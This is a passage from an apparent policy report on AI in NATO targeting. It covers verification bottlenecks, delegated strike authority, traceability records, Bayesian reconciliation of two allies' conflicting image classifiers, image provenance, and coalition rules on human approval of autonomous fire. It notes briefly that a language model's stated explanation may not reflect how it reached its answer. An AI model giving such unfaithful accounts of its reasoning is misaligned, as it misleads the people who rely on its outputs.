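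The goal of halving the time to a decision is also hard to judge without knowing how much of that time people now spend on checks. Suppose a target takes ten hours from first image to approval, including four hours of checks. To reach five hours without shortening the checks, NATO would have to cut everything else from six hours to one. If the checks take six of the ten hours, NATO cannot reach its goal without shortening them or running some of them at the same time. The trials would therefore be more informative if NATO planted errors like those described in the previous section and measured how many were caught, as well as how many hours were saved.

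### Can European forces target at this pace?

NATO struggled to strike 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011, according to *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* (Hart, 2025). Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 a day, at least 100 times as many. American forces averaged 342 strikes a day in Iran, with far more satellites, analysts and aircraft than any European country has. Identifying a target takes fewer resources than striking it, but 3,000 a day is still far beyond anything European forces have done.

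The RUSI study examines what a war with Russia would require, using Britain's planned Digital Targeting Web as its main example. The web is meant to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the British forces. A single Russian combined arms army might present thousands of possible targets. Its headquarters alone would account for at least 40 to 45 of these, and one such army recently had 170 drone crews.

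Confirming these targets may be harder than finding them. Radios and radars reveal their positions when they transmit, and equipment can pick out dozens of signals at once. But direction-finding is less accurate at long range, and an enemy can set up false transmitters. Tollast and colleagues expect staff to need an aircraft or satellite to confirm a target unless it is somewhere remote and unpopulated, and many units will want the same aircraft and satellites. If software nominates 1,000 targets a day and the available sensors can confirm 300, the queue will grow by 700 a day. Faster software would make the queue longer and put commanders under more pressure to strike unconfirmed targets.

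Approval is another bottleneck. British ministers and senior officials became used to close involvement in individual strikes during two decades of counter-terrorism. Tollast and colleagues argue that such close involvement would be impossible with hundreds of strikes a day and unreliable communications, so mid-level and even junior officers would have to decide. Some of those decisions would kill civilians, and ministers would answer for them. One official pointed out that the results of a strike appear on social media immediately, which probably makes ministers less willing to delegate these decisions.

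The study found disagreement within the defense ministry about how much is changing. One senior policymaker said modern targeting policy was "nothing fundamentally different" from that of recent decades. But slides from an industry day in March 2026 gave "automation by default, human by exception" as a principle for targeting. Practitioners often had no shared understanding of what their jobs would become. Several doubted that rigorous legal and ethical safeguards were necessary against enemies who ignore the rules.

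Another principle on the slides was that assurance, legal and ethical work and security "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". Tollast and colleagues reply that safeguards can no more speed up targeting than friction can speed up a moving object, a criticism that UK Defence Journal also reported. They are right about a single check on a single target, but a good check shared across a coalition could save time. If three allies each spend an hour checking the warehouse, they use three hours of staff time. A 90-minute check that all three accept would use half as much. The allies would lose two separate chances to notice a mistake, so the saving is worthwhile only if the longer check uses better sources.

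These findings come mainly from interviews and official documents rather than tests of European targeting staff, and they focus on Britain. Four technology and defense companies, Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales, supported the study, although RUSI says it keeps its independence. ICDS describes the adoption of military AI elsewhere in Europe as uneven, which could matter in a joint campaign. The RUSI study warns that an unconnected allied system might approve a target that another force has marked as a danger to civilians, and that allies might waste scarce missiles by striking the same target twice.

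### Mike Hart's case for delegating authority in advance

Hart is a retired Royal Air Force air vice-marshal and intelligence officer. He thinks NATO's targeting system is unfit for a war against an equal opponent and wants it to handle more than ten times as many targets without more staff. In Libya, a tenfold increase would have meant 200 to 300 targets a day. Each target would have received a tenth of the human attention, and the rest of the work would have been left to software or not done at all.

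Hart's best argument is about broken communications. He imagines a Swedish corvette, a Norwegian F-35 and Finnish ground troops in the Baltic, cut off from headquarters. If Russian artillery is shelling the Finns, they can't wait for a validation board they cannot reach. Unless someone has delegated authority to them beforehand, they must either hold fire or act without permission. Hart wants computing power and data close to the front so that such units can find and strike targets by themselves.

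Hart proposes a "command rheostat" that would tighten or loosen control according to the target and the situation. Political leaders would tightly control strikes that might risk nuclear escalation, while the system might act against targets such as missile launchers with no person directly involved. Hart notes that commanders already varied the level of control in Libya, Iraq and Syria, and that the Kosovo commander's ceiling of 20 expected civilian casualties worked in a similar way. His plan depends heavily on cloud computing, and he now advises Oracle, which sells it. That is a reason to get a second opinion on the technology, though the problem of severed communications is still real.

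Nobody has said which checks stay in place when a commander changes the targeting software's settings. NATO's principles call for "appropriate" judgment and "appropriate" human-machine interaction, and an ally could call almost any setting appropriate. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, warns that military AI creates more room for human error and miscalculation, so leaving the choice to a commander under fire would be risky.

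Delegation also does not remove the legal duty to verify a target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I puts that duty on those who plan or decide on an attack, so a corvette captain who makes that decision takes on the duty. She would need the means to verify the target, including a copy of the no-strike list.

A standard could therefore specify which requirements may be relaxed and which must always apply. The rank of the approving officer, the number of reviewers and the need for a formal board could vary. Searching the no-strike list, checking the age of the data and being able to call off the strike would always be required. For an enemy gun firing from an empty field, these checks might take seconds, and software could handle most of them. For a warehouse in a town, a person would need to confirm what is inside, even on a busy day.

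Allies need a separate rule for units that lose their connection, because a unit's copy of the no-strike list stops updating when the link goes down. They might agree that a unit can keep striking targets in open country for as long as it is cut off, but that its authority to strike targets in towns lapses once its list is more than, say, 72 hours old. Governments would argue about the limit, but the unit's captain would know it before fighting began.

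### What traceability would require at the warehouse

NATO's text on traceability refers to "review methodologies, sources, and procedures" and to verification at NATO or national level. It is about AI applications in general and does not mention individual outputs. A lenient ally could argue that a technical manual and a national test report satisfy it, in which case the officer at the warehouse would not have to record anything.

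A stricter reading would let another ally reconstruct why this particular building became a target. The officer's record would need roughly these entries:

| Entry | How to record it | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, label and score | Automatically | A fault known to affect that version |
| Date and sensor of each image | Automatically | Trucks that left eleven days ago |
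| Where each piece of evidence came from, and whether one prompted the search for another | Partly by hand | Two clues that are really one |
| Lists searched, their dates and the search radius | Automatically | A clinic that opened after the last update |
| What each reviewer opened and for how long | Automatically | Approval after a few seconds |
| Warnings overridden, by whom and why | By hand | A commander in a hurry |
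| What was actually in the building | By hand, after the strike | Flour |

A language model's explanation of why it chose the warehouse would be a poor substitute for these entries, because such explanations do not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

The record would take little time to make, so speed is a weak reason for leaving traceability vague. If the handwritten parts took three minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take 50 hours, or just over six eight-hour shifts. The half-hour check by two people would take 125 shifts for the same number.

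Secrecy can keep allies from checking whether several reports share a source. The Americans, for example, blacked out the sources of four reports on Hawija. A common format could partly solve this by giving each source a random code valid only for that target. If all four reports carried the code K7, a Dutch officer would know that they came from one source without learning what it was. The ally that owned the intelligence would still have to assign the codes honestly.

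Such a record mainly helps investigators unless someone reads it before the strike, which is why Hamre proposed fuller target folders after Belgrade. NATO could have its shared software block a nomination from going forward for approval if it has no image date, or if someone overrode a warning without giving a reason. The officer whose aircraft would bomb the warehouse would then see that the picture was eleven days old and could ask for a new one.

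## Two allied AI models that give a commander opposite answers

A complete record would help the officer at the warehouse judge one model's output, but she has a harder problem if a second ally's model labels the same building civilian. Major General Paul Lynch, a British Royal Marine and NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, described this situation on 4 May 2026 at a Colorado conference on geospatial intelligence (information about places, drawn mainly from satellite images and maps).

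### Lynch's scenario and what he asked for

In the scenario, two NATO members each have a national AI model trained on images that the country labelled by its own conventions. The two countries send the same commander reports that contradict each other. Breaking Defense's *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* calls the scenario hypothetical. ClearanceJobs (2026) writes that such conflicts are already happening, but gives no example.

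Lynch asked for agreed standards on how countries train and document their models, how they attribute AI-enabled products, and how much confidence is enough to act on in a given context. He also wants common metadata (the descriptive information attached to a file) and common interfaces, so that allies don't have to build a custom connection for every new partner. He said the next three years would determine whether NATO does this before the technology outpaces its rules. That leaves until about May 2029, a short time given that NATO's certification standard is already almost three years late.

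Military Times' *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says* (2026) reports that Lynch wants one common AI model. Breaking Defense quotes him asking for "common AI model documentation", which is very different and probably what he meant. If every ally used the same model, the commander would stop receiving contradictory reports, but she would also lose her second opinion, because every ally would misidentify the same buildings.

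Lynch also wants allies to invest in working relationships. Zoldi (2026), in *NATO's GEOINT Imperative*, relays Lynch's account of early 2022, when approvals that should have taken weeks took days because the officials involved knew and trusted each other. A phone call between such officials might quickly reveal that one model often gets warehouses wrong, provided somebody has measured its error rate on them.

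### Working out the odds

Suppose model A flags 90 percent of military sites as military, but also 10 percent of civilian ones. For model B, the figures are 80 and 20 percent. A classifies the warehouse as military, and B classifies it as civilian. Although A is the better model, whether to accept its answer depends on what share of similar buildings are military.

Take 1,000 similar sites, half of them military:

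- Of the 500 military sites, A flags 450. B misses 20 percent of those, so it labels 90 of them civilian.
- Of the 500 civilian sites, A wrongly flags 50. B correctly labels 80 percent of those civilian, which is 40.

This pair of answers therefore comes up at 130 sites, 90 of which are military, so the chance that the warehouse is military is about 69 percent.

If only 100 of the 1,000 sites are military and both models are as accurate as before, A flags 90 of the military sites, and B labels 18 of those civilian. A also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 civilian sites, and B labels 72 of those civilian. The same pair of answers therefore comes up at 90 sites, but only 18 of them are military, so the chance that such a site is military is 20 percent.

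Bayes' rule gives the same results more quickly. A's answer is nine times as likely at a military site as at a civilian one (0.9 divided by 0.1), and B's is a quarter as likely (0.2 divided by 0.8). Together, the two answers multiply the odds that the site is military by 9 × 1/4, or 2.25. If half of such sites are military, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, a 69 percent chance that this one is military. If one in ten is military, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a 20 percent chance.

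Intelligence staff would have to estimate the starting odds, which neither model supplies, perhaps from earlier inspections of similar buildings. They could then do the calculation with a high and a low estimate. If the results are 69 and 20 percent, the models' outputs don't settle the question, and neither figure seems close to the "reasonable certainty" that NATO requires for positive identification.

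With these error rates, the models would also give opposite answers on 26 percent of sites, whatever share of the sites is military. If a coalition ran both models on 342 sites a day, the average daily number of targets struck in Iran, they would give opposite answers on about 89. If two people each spent half an hour reviewing every one of those 89 sites, the work would take about 11 eight-hour shifts a day. That workload is manageable, so allies could agree to send all such sites to human reviewers, who must consult a source that neither model used.

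### When both models learned from the same images

The sum assumes that B is no more likely to be wrong about a site when A is wrong about it. That is probably false if both models learned from the same images. If those images included flour depots mislabelled as rocket stores, both models may have learned the same mistake. The table shows how much this matters when 100 of the 1,000 sites are military. Each model's own error rate is the same in every row.

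| How B's errors relate to A's | Military share when A says military and B says civilian | Military share when both say military |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 18 of 90 (20%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| B misses every military site that A misses, but their false alarms are unrelated | 10 of 82 (12%) | 80 of 98 (82%) |
| B repeats all of A's errors | 10 of 10 (100%) | 80 of 170 (47%) |

In the last row, B also mislabels every civilian building that A mislabels as military. So if A labels a building military and B labels it civilian, it must be military. The commander learns very little when the models agree. If both label a building military, the chance that it is military is 47 percent, slightly below the 50 percent that A's label would give alone.

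Real models would probably fall between these extremes, but allies could not tell where from each model's error rate alone. They would have to run both models on the same test sites and count how often both are wrong about the same site.

The overlap between allies' models may well grow. Zoldi notes that smaller allies can now buy commercial satellite images they could never have collected themselves. ICDS describes American dominance of the AI industry and wants Europeans to build their own AI. If two allies train on the same company's images or adapt the same American model, the answers they send the commander may not be independent. More European models would probably produce more contradictions, but agreement between them and American models would be stronger evidence that the answer is correct.

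### What should travel with an AI output

The officer can't do the sum, or know when to distrust it, unless each output arrives with certain information:

- **Model and version.** The error rates apply only to the version that testers measured.
- **Training data.** This shows whether A and B learned from the same images, and how each country labelled them. One country may call any building with army trucks outside "military", while another goes by what is stored inside. Both models could then be right by their own conventions.
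- **Measured error rates, and where testers measured them.** Suppose A's false alarm rate was 10 percent in desert tests but is 30 percent in this town. The 69 percent falls to 43, and the 20 percent falls to 8.
- **Age of the imagery.** If A saw an eleven-day-old picture and B saw yesterday's, the trucks may simply have left.
- **Confidence scale.** Unless both models' scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the model is right, a 0.91 from A and a 0.91 from B may mean different things. A score calibrated where half the sites are military will also be too high where only one in ten is.
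- **Human edits.** If B's analyst changed the label after reading A's report, the two answers are no longer separate.

Some existing formats, such as SAPIENT, a British standard for connecting sensors from different makers, carry part of this information. SAPIENT messages must state the time and the sender. *SAPIENT Interface Control Document* (Marshall, Faulkner and Mann, 2023) also provides for an optional confidence value from 0 to 1 and an optional declaration of the sensor's error performance. A message that combines several detections can list the originals, which could show the officer that two reports rest on one observation. The detection message has no dedicated field for training data or human edits. According to the British government's guidance page, *SAPIENT networked autonomous sensing*, NATO will base a recommendation for counter-drone systems on SAPIENT, which is a narrower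 use than judging what a warehouse contains.

MISB 0903, a format for marking targets in video, has fields for the time, sensor, confidence and algorithm, according to ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*. It also has a field for the "ontology", the set of categories a label comes from, which would help where national conventions differ.

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has gone further on human edits. According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the agency labels its "machine-generated GEOINT" with a matrix that shows whether a machine analyzed the image, distributed the product or did both. This is useful, but readers still need to know how often the machine is wrong.

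The NGA also began a pilot program in 2024 to accredit AI models by examining how developers build and test them (NGA, 2024). By May 2026 it was inviting companies to submit their image-recognition models for a 90-day accreditation process (ISS Tracker, *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, 2026). Models A and B could both be accredited and still give a commander opposite answers.

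### Proof that an image is genuine

An enemy could also send both models a fake image. In *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) propose that commanders require a calibrated statement of how likely a file is to be authentic. The two law students have also drafted an annex on this for rules of engagement.

The statement would combine three kinds of evidence. A cryptographic signature protects a record of the file's origin and edits. A watermark is a hidden signal that an AI generator puts into its output. A zero-knowledge proof shows that an approved model produced the file, without revealing how the model works. A formula combines the scores for all three, and Bayes' rule turns the result into a probability of authenticity. The proposed minimum is 0.95 for a strike in a populated area and 0.85 in an uninhabited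 one. Below the minimum, the commander would have to hold off and seek further verification.

That last rule is sensible, but the success rates need to improve. In tests on AI-generated images, audio and video, signatures verified 99.8 percent of untouched files but none that had gone through ordinary cropping and compression, which strip out the signed record. An ally that cropped a satellite image would have to sign it again. The combined method recognized 92 percent of files after such processing, but only 41 percent after deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

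With the paper's weights for populated areas, even a file that passes all three tests perfectly scores only 1 − (0.45 × 0.75 × 0.80), or 0.73, which is below the formula's threshold of 0.95. For court evidence, the paper converts such a score into a likelihood ratio by dividing it by one minus itself, which here gives 2.7. If commanders used the same conversion, they would have to be about 88 percent sure before the tests to reach 0.95. Like the sum for A and B, the formula also assumes that the kinds of evidence it combines are independent. It counts a generator's watermark in the file's favor, although finding one in a supposed satellite photograph would suggest that the photograph is fake. A signature from the satellite's operator would be much more useful.

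Even perfect proof of origin would not show that the target is lawful. A model can still misclassify a flour depot as a rocket store from a genuine photograph. A signature also cannot show whether the trucks have left since the photograph was taken, or whether the expected harm to the clinic would be excessive. The failure at Minab involved outdated data, so a test of authenticity would probably have found nothing wrong. Allies would need to display the probability that the data is authentic separately from the probability that the target is military, because an officer could easily read "0.95 authentic" as "0.95 military".

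### Why allies hold this information back

NATO's 32 members have 32 classification systems. An ally may be free to release the label "military" but not the name of the satellite or the images used to train the model. Lynch wants sharing to be the default, with controls that let information through to trusted partners. Zuber and Herr (2026), in *Fusion on paper or in practice?*, argue that NATO designed its systems for occasional crises rather than constant pressure. In such a crisis, officials can clear documents one at a time, but they could not do that for 89 contradictions a day. A standard could put the secret details in separate fields, so that allies can share the image date and error rates without revealing those details.

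Allies also disagree about where to keep shared data. A comment in RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025) says there is little consensus across NATO on what counts as a "sovereign" cloud, which delays purchases and complicates interoperability.

Commercial images avoid some of these problems. The NGA's director, Bredenkamp, said they have helped partnerships because they are unclassified and shareable (Via Satellite, *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce*, 2026). But Lynch said commercial data mostly enters NATO through "exceptions and workarounds", and he listed contract frameworks among the things that need rewriting. A contract might let an ally look at an image but not train a model on it or pass on the seller's AI analysis. On 17 November 2026, NATO (2026) and the US Space Force announced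 a Global Data Marketplace to speed up purchases of commercial data, products and services. Before listing sellers of AI analysis there, NATO could require them to document their models, while they still have a contract to win.

Error rates may be the hardest information to get, because an enemy who learns what a model misses can hide weapons accordingly. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep error rates secret. SAPIENT's designers worded its message definitions so that nobody could trace them to a particular sensor's capabilities.

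Allies could reveal less by sending only the ratio the calculation needs. A's ratio of 9 fits a model that flags 90 percent of military sites and 10 percent of civilian ones, or one that flags 45 percent and 5 percent. Anyone who saw A's exact ratios for both "military" and "civilian" answers could work out the rates, so allies would probably want to round the ratios. If an ally won't give even a rounded ratio, the officer has no sound way to weigh its model's answer against another's, though she can still treat the answer as a reason to order a new image.

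## Proposals to settle whose rules govern a shared strike

Even if the new image settles the dispute between the two models and every ally accepts that the warehouse holds rockets, they may still disagree about whether their rules allow a strike. In this case they have time to argue, and the state that owns the aircraft can refuse to carry out the strike. A system that fires within seconds leaves no time for that, so allies would have to decide beforehand whose rules it follows.

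Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, proposes that shared systems automatically apply the strictest rule of any participating state. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, wants allies to agree which judgments must stay with people. Oktenli writes mainly about autonomous weapons, and Summers about software that advises.

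Allies are already learning to operate one another's autonomous systems. Global Security Review's *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (2026), also by Oktenli, describes a February 2026 exercise in which Australia, Britain and the United States tested about thirty autonomous capabilities. In earlier rounds, each navy had shown it could control the others' systems. The US Air Force still treats the legal questions as unsettled. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare* lists differing national rules of engagement and what gives an autonomous system its "nationality" as research questions.

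### What each ally requires now

| State | Current position | Could a weapon choose targets by itself inside an approved area? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Yes, after senior review |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Probably, if people set suitable limits |
| Germany | The 2021 governing parties rejected lethal weapons entirely without human control | Depends on whether limits set beforehand count as control |
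| Australia | General principles, with no published standard for AI targeting | Unclear |

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09. Oktenli notes that official American guidance calls it flexible, and that the United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", which NATO expert bodies have used. Watts says in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* that Britain could not simply adopt the directive, because the British and American defense ministries have different procedures and structures. President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026, so allies can't treat its text as fixed.

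The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy also widens the gap with Europe. ICDS describes it as putting speed first and rejecting regulatory constraints, while European governments care more about safe and accountable adoption. Faster adoption could leave European officers working with American software that their own lawyers and testers have not had time to examine, though it does not by itself change when a machine may fire.

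Oktenli's evidence for Germany is the 2021 coalition agreement, in which the parties also promised to press for an international ban. That coalition has since left office, so the agreement is weak evidence of what a German officer would have to do today.

Australia's defense department published an AI policy in March 2026, but an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, argues that commanders still lack an operational standard. In its hypothetical example, an Australian officer has 90 seconds to approve a strike that a partner's model recommends with a confidence of 0.94. She asks her legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article reports that, in practice, Australians in coalitions work to whichever standard the partner built into the tool. It suggests that the legal adviser always ask whether Australian rules of engagement permit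 the strike, regardless of the partner's standard.

The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I, so the same article is not quite right to call it the legal standard common to the American, British and NATO wording. Customary law still binds the United States on distinction and proportionality, but rules that exist only in the treaty do not. Allies therefore could not assume that every provision of the treaty belongs in a common rule set.

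### Is Britain changing its rule?

Britain's current policy dates from 2022. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that ministers were re-examining whether humans must always choose targets (*UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*). Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop, but also that forces must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required". He insisted that this fitted existing policy.

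No official source confirms a change. In February 2026 the defense minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that any system supporting targeting needs context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026). In April he explicitly ruled out autonomous capabilities without such involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). Both answers came before the Financial Times report, so they can't show what ministers decided afterwards.

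The newspaper also mentioned a government review of the rules for autonomous systems. The Ministry of Defence's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) mainly covers safety and operational regulations, from testing to deployment, rather than this rule. Its published scope does not mention who chooses targets. In July Pollard said the aim was to ease the burden on industry, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK reviewing rules that slow drone testing, MPs told*. A Foreign Office answer of 20 October, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), restated Britain's support for safe, legal and ethical military AI but announced no change.

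Britain could change its practice without rewording its policy. Carns said some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them. In *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, the campaign group Article 36 criticized the 2022 policy for leaving out several limits, including control over how long and across how wide an area a weapon operates, and an understanding of what will make it attack. Without such limits, an ally would struggle to tell whether a particular British system broke the British rule.

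### Oktenli's four steps

Oktenli describes three allies on one network. Ally A requires a person to authorize each engagement. Ally B lets the system engage on its own inside an approved area. Ally C treats the same action as routine self-defense that needs no specific authorization. An officer could not work out which ally's rule applies from NATO's six principles, which NATO calls a "common baseline".

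Before fielding a shared system, each state would declare its authority threshold in a form that software can read. The system would apply the strictest declared threshold and log which one it applied at the moment of action. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in coalition exercises.

Applying "the strictest threshold" is complicated because one ally can be stricter about approval and another about civilian casualties. In the table below, the row on human approval comes from Oktenli, and the other figures are invented.

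| Rule | Ally A | Ally B | Ally C | What the system would apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Every engagement | Not inside the approved area | Not in self-defense | Every engagement |
| Most expected civilian deaths | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Oldest image allowed | 72 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

The combined rule is stricter than any of the three allies' own rules. The limits of B and C would block a strike that Ally A would approve with a 60-hour-old image. The log would therefore need to record which ally each limit came from, not just one "strictest" ally.

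A log would also help investigators after a bad strike. Oktenli names three candidates for accountability: the state whose platform fired, the state whose sensors or data cued it, and the commander who set the network's threshold. Nobody has designated one in advance. But a record that the software had permission to fire does not settle who was legally responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that, for AI agents generally, current technical protocols can show that someone authorized an agent, but not whether that person had valid legal authority.

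Rehearsal is probably the easiest of the four steps to start with. Allies could run 50 old targets through the combined rule and count how many it blocks, then remove one ally's limits and count again. They might also find that two allies with the same declared limit of five civilian deaths were counting different things.

Oktenli argues that NATO has treated interoperability as a property of equipment. But the NATO definition that Goddard (2017) quotes covers procedures as well as technology. NATO could therefore add authority thresholds to its existing concept of interoperability, though members would have to disclose and agree on much more.

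### Twenty seconds to impact

Now suppose ships from the three allies are sailing together, a missile is 20 seconds from hitting one of them, and human approval takes 45 seconds (both times are invented). Under B's or C's rule, the system could fire at the missile immediately. Under the strictest rule, it would have to wait for approval, which would come 25 seconds after the missile hit.

If the missile is 20 seconds away and the interceptor needs 8 seconds to reach it, faster approval would help only if the officer could notice the alert, understand it and decide within 12 seconds. Earlier warning would also help. A 45-second approval and an 8-second interception require 53 seconds of warning. At 300 meters per second, the warning would have to come when the missile is about 16 kilometers away instead of 6.

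| Threat or target | Time available | Time left after a 45-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Missile 6 km away, flying at 300 m/s | 20 seconds | None |
| Drone 6 km away, flying at 50 m/s | 2 minutes | 75 seconds |
| Gun that will move in 10 minutes | 10 minutes | More than 9 minutes |
| The warehouse | Days | Days |

Waiting for approval is disastrous against the missile but does almost no harm at the warehouse. The number of targets also matters, because if ten drones arrive together and one officer needs 45 seconds for each, she can approve only two interceptions before the drones hit.

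An exception for incoming weapons would remove most of this drawback. Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer*, a more detailed proposal along the same lines, would let a single participant authorize interception of a confirmed inbound threat. Allies would have to define the exception narrowly, or Ally C could call much of an air campaign self-defense. The exception could cover the missile in flight but not the launcher, which may be parked next to a school.

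### One state's veto over the others

In earlier coalitions, an ally that refused a strike usually kept only its own forces out, and planners could offer the target to someone else. Under Oktenli's default, one ally's refusal would stop the whole shared system. This could block many strikes even if every ally is fairly permissive. If each of eight allies would block one strike in 20, and their objections are unrelated, only 66 percent of strikes would pass all eight. With 32 allies, only 19 percent would pass. The true figures would be higher because several allies would probably refuse the same risky targets.

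This objection is analysis rather than a published criticism, but the protocol proposed in Geopolitical Monitor answers it well. The protocol would count only states taking part in the operation and set different requirements for different kinds of action. Software would first calculate the highest level of autonomy that every participant accepts. States would then use digital signatures to authorize actions below that ceiling. Intercepting a missile could require one state's signature, attacking a category of target vetted beforehand could require a majority, and any other attack could require all of them.

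For a patrol by the United States, Japan, India and Australia, the protocol would by default require two of four signatures to attack targets vetted beforehand. If jamming split the ships into two pairs, each pair would still have two signatures and could authorize attacks the other opposed. To guard against this, the protocol would reduce the coalition's authority whenever contact broke down. Requiring three signatures would be a simpler safeguard, because at most one side of a split could have three, but neither pair could then attack.

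The common ceiling also protects cautious allies less than it may seem to, because it limits how independently a machine may act but not how many civilian deaths an attack may cause. Unless Japan had also declared a limit on civilian deaths, two states could sign for a strike that a Japanese officer would have refused because a clinic was too close.

Mavračić, in *Boundary Crossing*, promotes a different design in which each drone follows only its own state's rules. In the paper's example, one drone finds a possible target less than a minute after its rules changed. The software blocks the strike and alerts the mission commander, while the other drones carry on under their own rules. This design is much closer to the old red card and avoids the general veto. But a permissive ally could still strike using data from a cautious ally's sensor, which Oktenli wants to prevent.

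### Disclosing the rules

Oktenli wants allies to publish standardized profiles of their rules of engagement, though he warns in Global Security Review that visibly different rules give adversaries "a map of where the alliance hesitates". States keep these rules secret partly because enemies can exploit them. If an enemy learned that allied systems never fire within 200 meters of a school, for example, it could park its launchers beside schools.

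The strictest-rule default may be the best reply, although this too is analysis. If every system on the network follows one combined rule, an enemy that provokes them cannot easily tell which ally is most cautious, though it could still learn the combined rule by provoking them repeatedly. States might also release their exact limits only to the software, which would return "permitted" or "not permitted". An ally could then work out the limits by submitting invented targets with zero expected deaths, then one, then two, so the system would have to restrict such queries.

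Geopolitical Monitor proposes a way to keep the logs secret as well. Each state would keep its own log and publish only a hash of the relevant entries. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Allies could later confirm, without seeing all the other entries, that nobody had altered a particular one.

Hashing does not hide a very predictable entry. If an entry can contain only "approved by A", "approved by B" or "approved by C", an ally can hash all three and see which one matches. Adding a secret random number to each entry before hashing would fix this, but it would not help if an officer had recorded something false.

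### Rules that resist encoding

Software can easily check whether an image is more than 48 hours old, but it has no comparable way to check whether an officer exercised an "appropriate" level of judgment. The American and British rules both depend on context, and no one could have listed every context beforehand.

In this report's analysis, a state could encode the situations in which the software must refer the decision to a person. For example, Britain might require a call to an officer for any target in a town or within 200 meters of a listed clinic. The officer would have to be reachable and have enough time and information to decide, but the system would not need a formula for appropriate human involvement.

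Geopolitical Monitor proposes sorting national rules into levels, such as defensive interception only or human-supervised engagement, and matching each ally's levels with those of the others. In its example, an American level with a human veto maps onto a partner's level with a mandatory override. This match could be misleading if the American operator had three seconds to use the veto and the partner's operator had thirty, because the American would have less real power to intervene. Setting a minimum decision time would make the comparison more accurate.

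If a profile is too ambiguous to match, the protocol limits the coalition to the most conservative level its members can jointly support. A state that dislikes that result would have a reason to write a clearer rule.

### Striking outside the shared system

A powerful ally that finds the combined rule too strict could strike through its own network. None of Oktenli's four steps would prevent this, and a stricter default would make it more tempting. (Again, this is analysis.)

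Allies could respond by attaching conditions to their data. If Ally A's radar found the target, A's requirement for human approval would be attached to the radar data, and the recipient could use the data only on a network that enforced that requirement. This would give an ally with valuable sensors some leverage, but it would have little effect on the United States when American satellites can find the same target.

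A country that depends on its partner's software would find it hard to withhold data whenever the partner wanted looser rules, as Britain's position illustrates. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) describe Britain's continuing reliance on American technology and worries in London about an American "kill switch". In September 2026 the British and American governments announced an AI and autonomy partnership meant to increase interoperability.

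The default could still be worthwhile even if some strikes moved outside it. A cautious ally would know that its own systems and data had not contributed to a strike its rules forbade. But fewer allies would see the strikes that moved outside the default before they happened.

### "Could we" and "should we"

Summers starts from a different problem, that a strike can satisfy every encoded rule and still be a bad idea. He writes that in British targeting practice, the legal adviser considers whether a strike could comply with international law ("could we"), while a policy adviser answers "should we?"

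In his example, intelligence has located an enemy commander responsible for scores of coalition deaths in a compound in a crowded area. The target is positively identified and a strike is legally viable. But the strike can still anger a third party whose support a peace settlement will need, divide the coalition, or lead local people to stop supplying it with intelligence. That harm might outweigh the benefit of killing the commander.

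The warehouse could pose the same problem. Suppose its owner is also the mayor, who is negotiating the town's surrender. The rockets would still make the building a lawful target, and the target file would probably not mention the negotiations. Better image recognition would not help, because the important fact is political.

Summers does not think armed forces can keep their present model of oversight and also target at machine speed. He wants them to redesign oversight, and he wants allied governments to agree which judgments should stay human now, before they fully integrate the systems. He wants the technology to improve oversight as well as speed. For instance, software might search for ongoing talks or recent complaints from a partner and show them to the policy adviser.

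This agreement would be easier to reach than a shared numerical threshold, because no government would have to reveal how many civilian deaths it accepts. But it could be as vague as NATO's principles. An ally could promise that a human always answers "should we?" while allowing that person only 43 seconds to decide. To work as a check, the agreement would have to specify who answers, what information they receive and which targets can be struck without asking the question.

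Under one workable rule, only targets in towns, targets near a border and named people would need individual "should we" decisions. For a target such as a rocket launcher in an empty field, political leaders could decide for the whole category before the campaign. They would have to revisit that decision when circumstances changed, for example when a ceasefire was close.

Summers perhaps separates the legal question, "could we", too sharply from "should we". He says that legal compliance is demanding but applies established rules within a fairly well-defined framework. But no agreed formula settles whether an attack is proportionate, so an alliance that kept "should we" for people and left all of "could we" to software would be giving software one of the hardest judgments in targeting.

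The risk of dividing a coalition is also difficult for one state to judge alone. An American policy adviser may not know that a strike would bring down a partner's government. The adviser would have to ask the partner about such strikes, but operating at machine speed tends to leave too little time for that consultation.

### When helping with a strike brings responsibility

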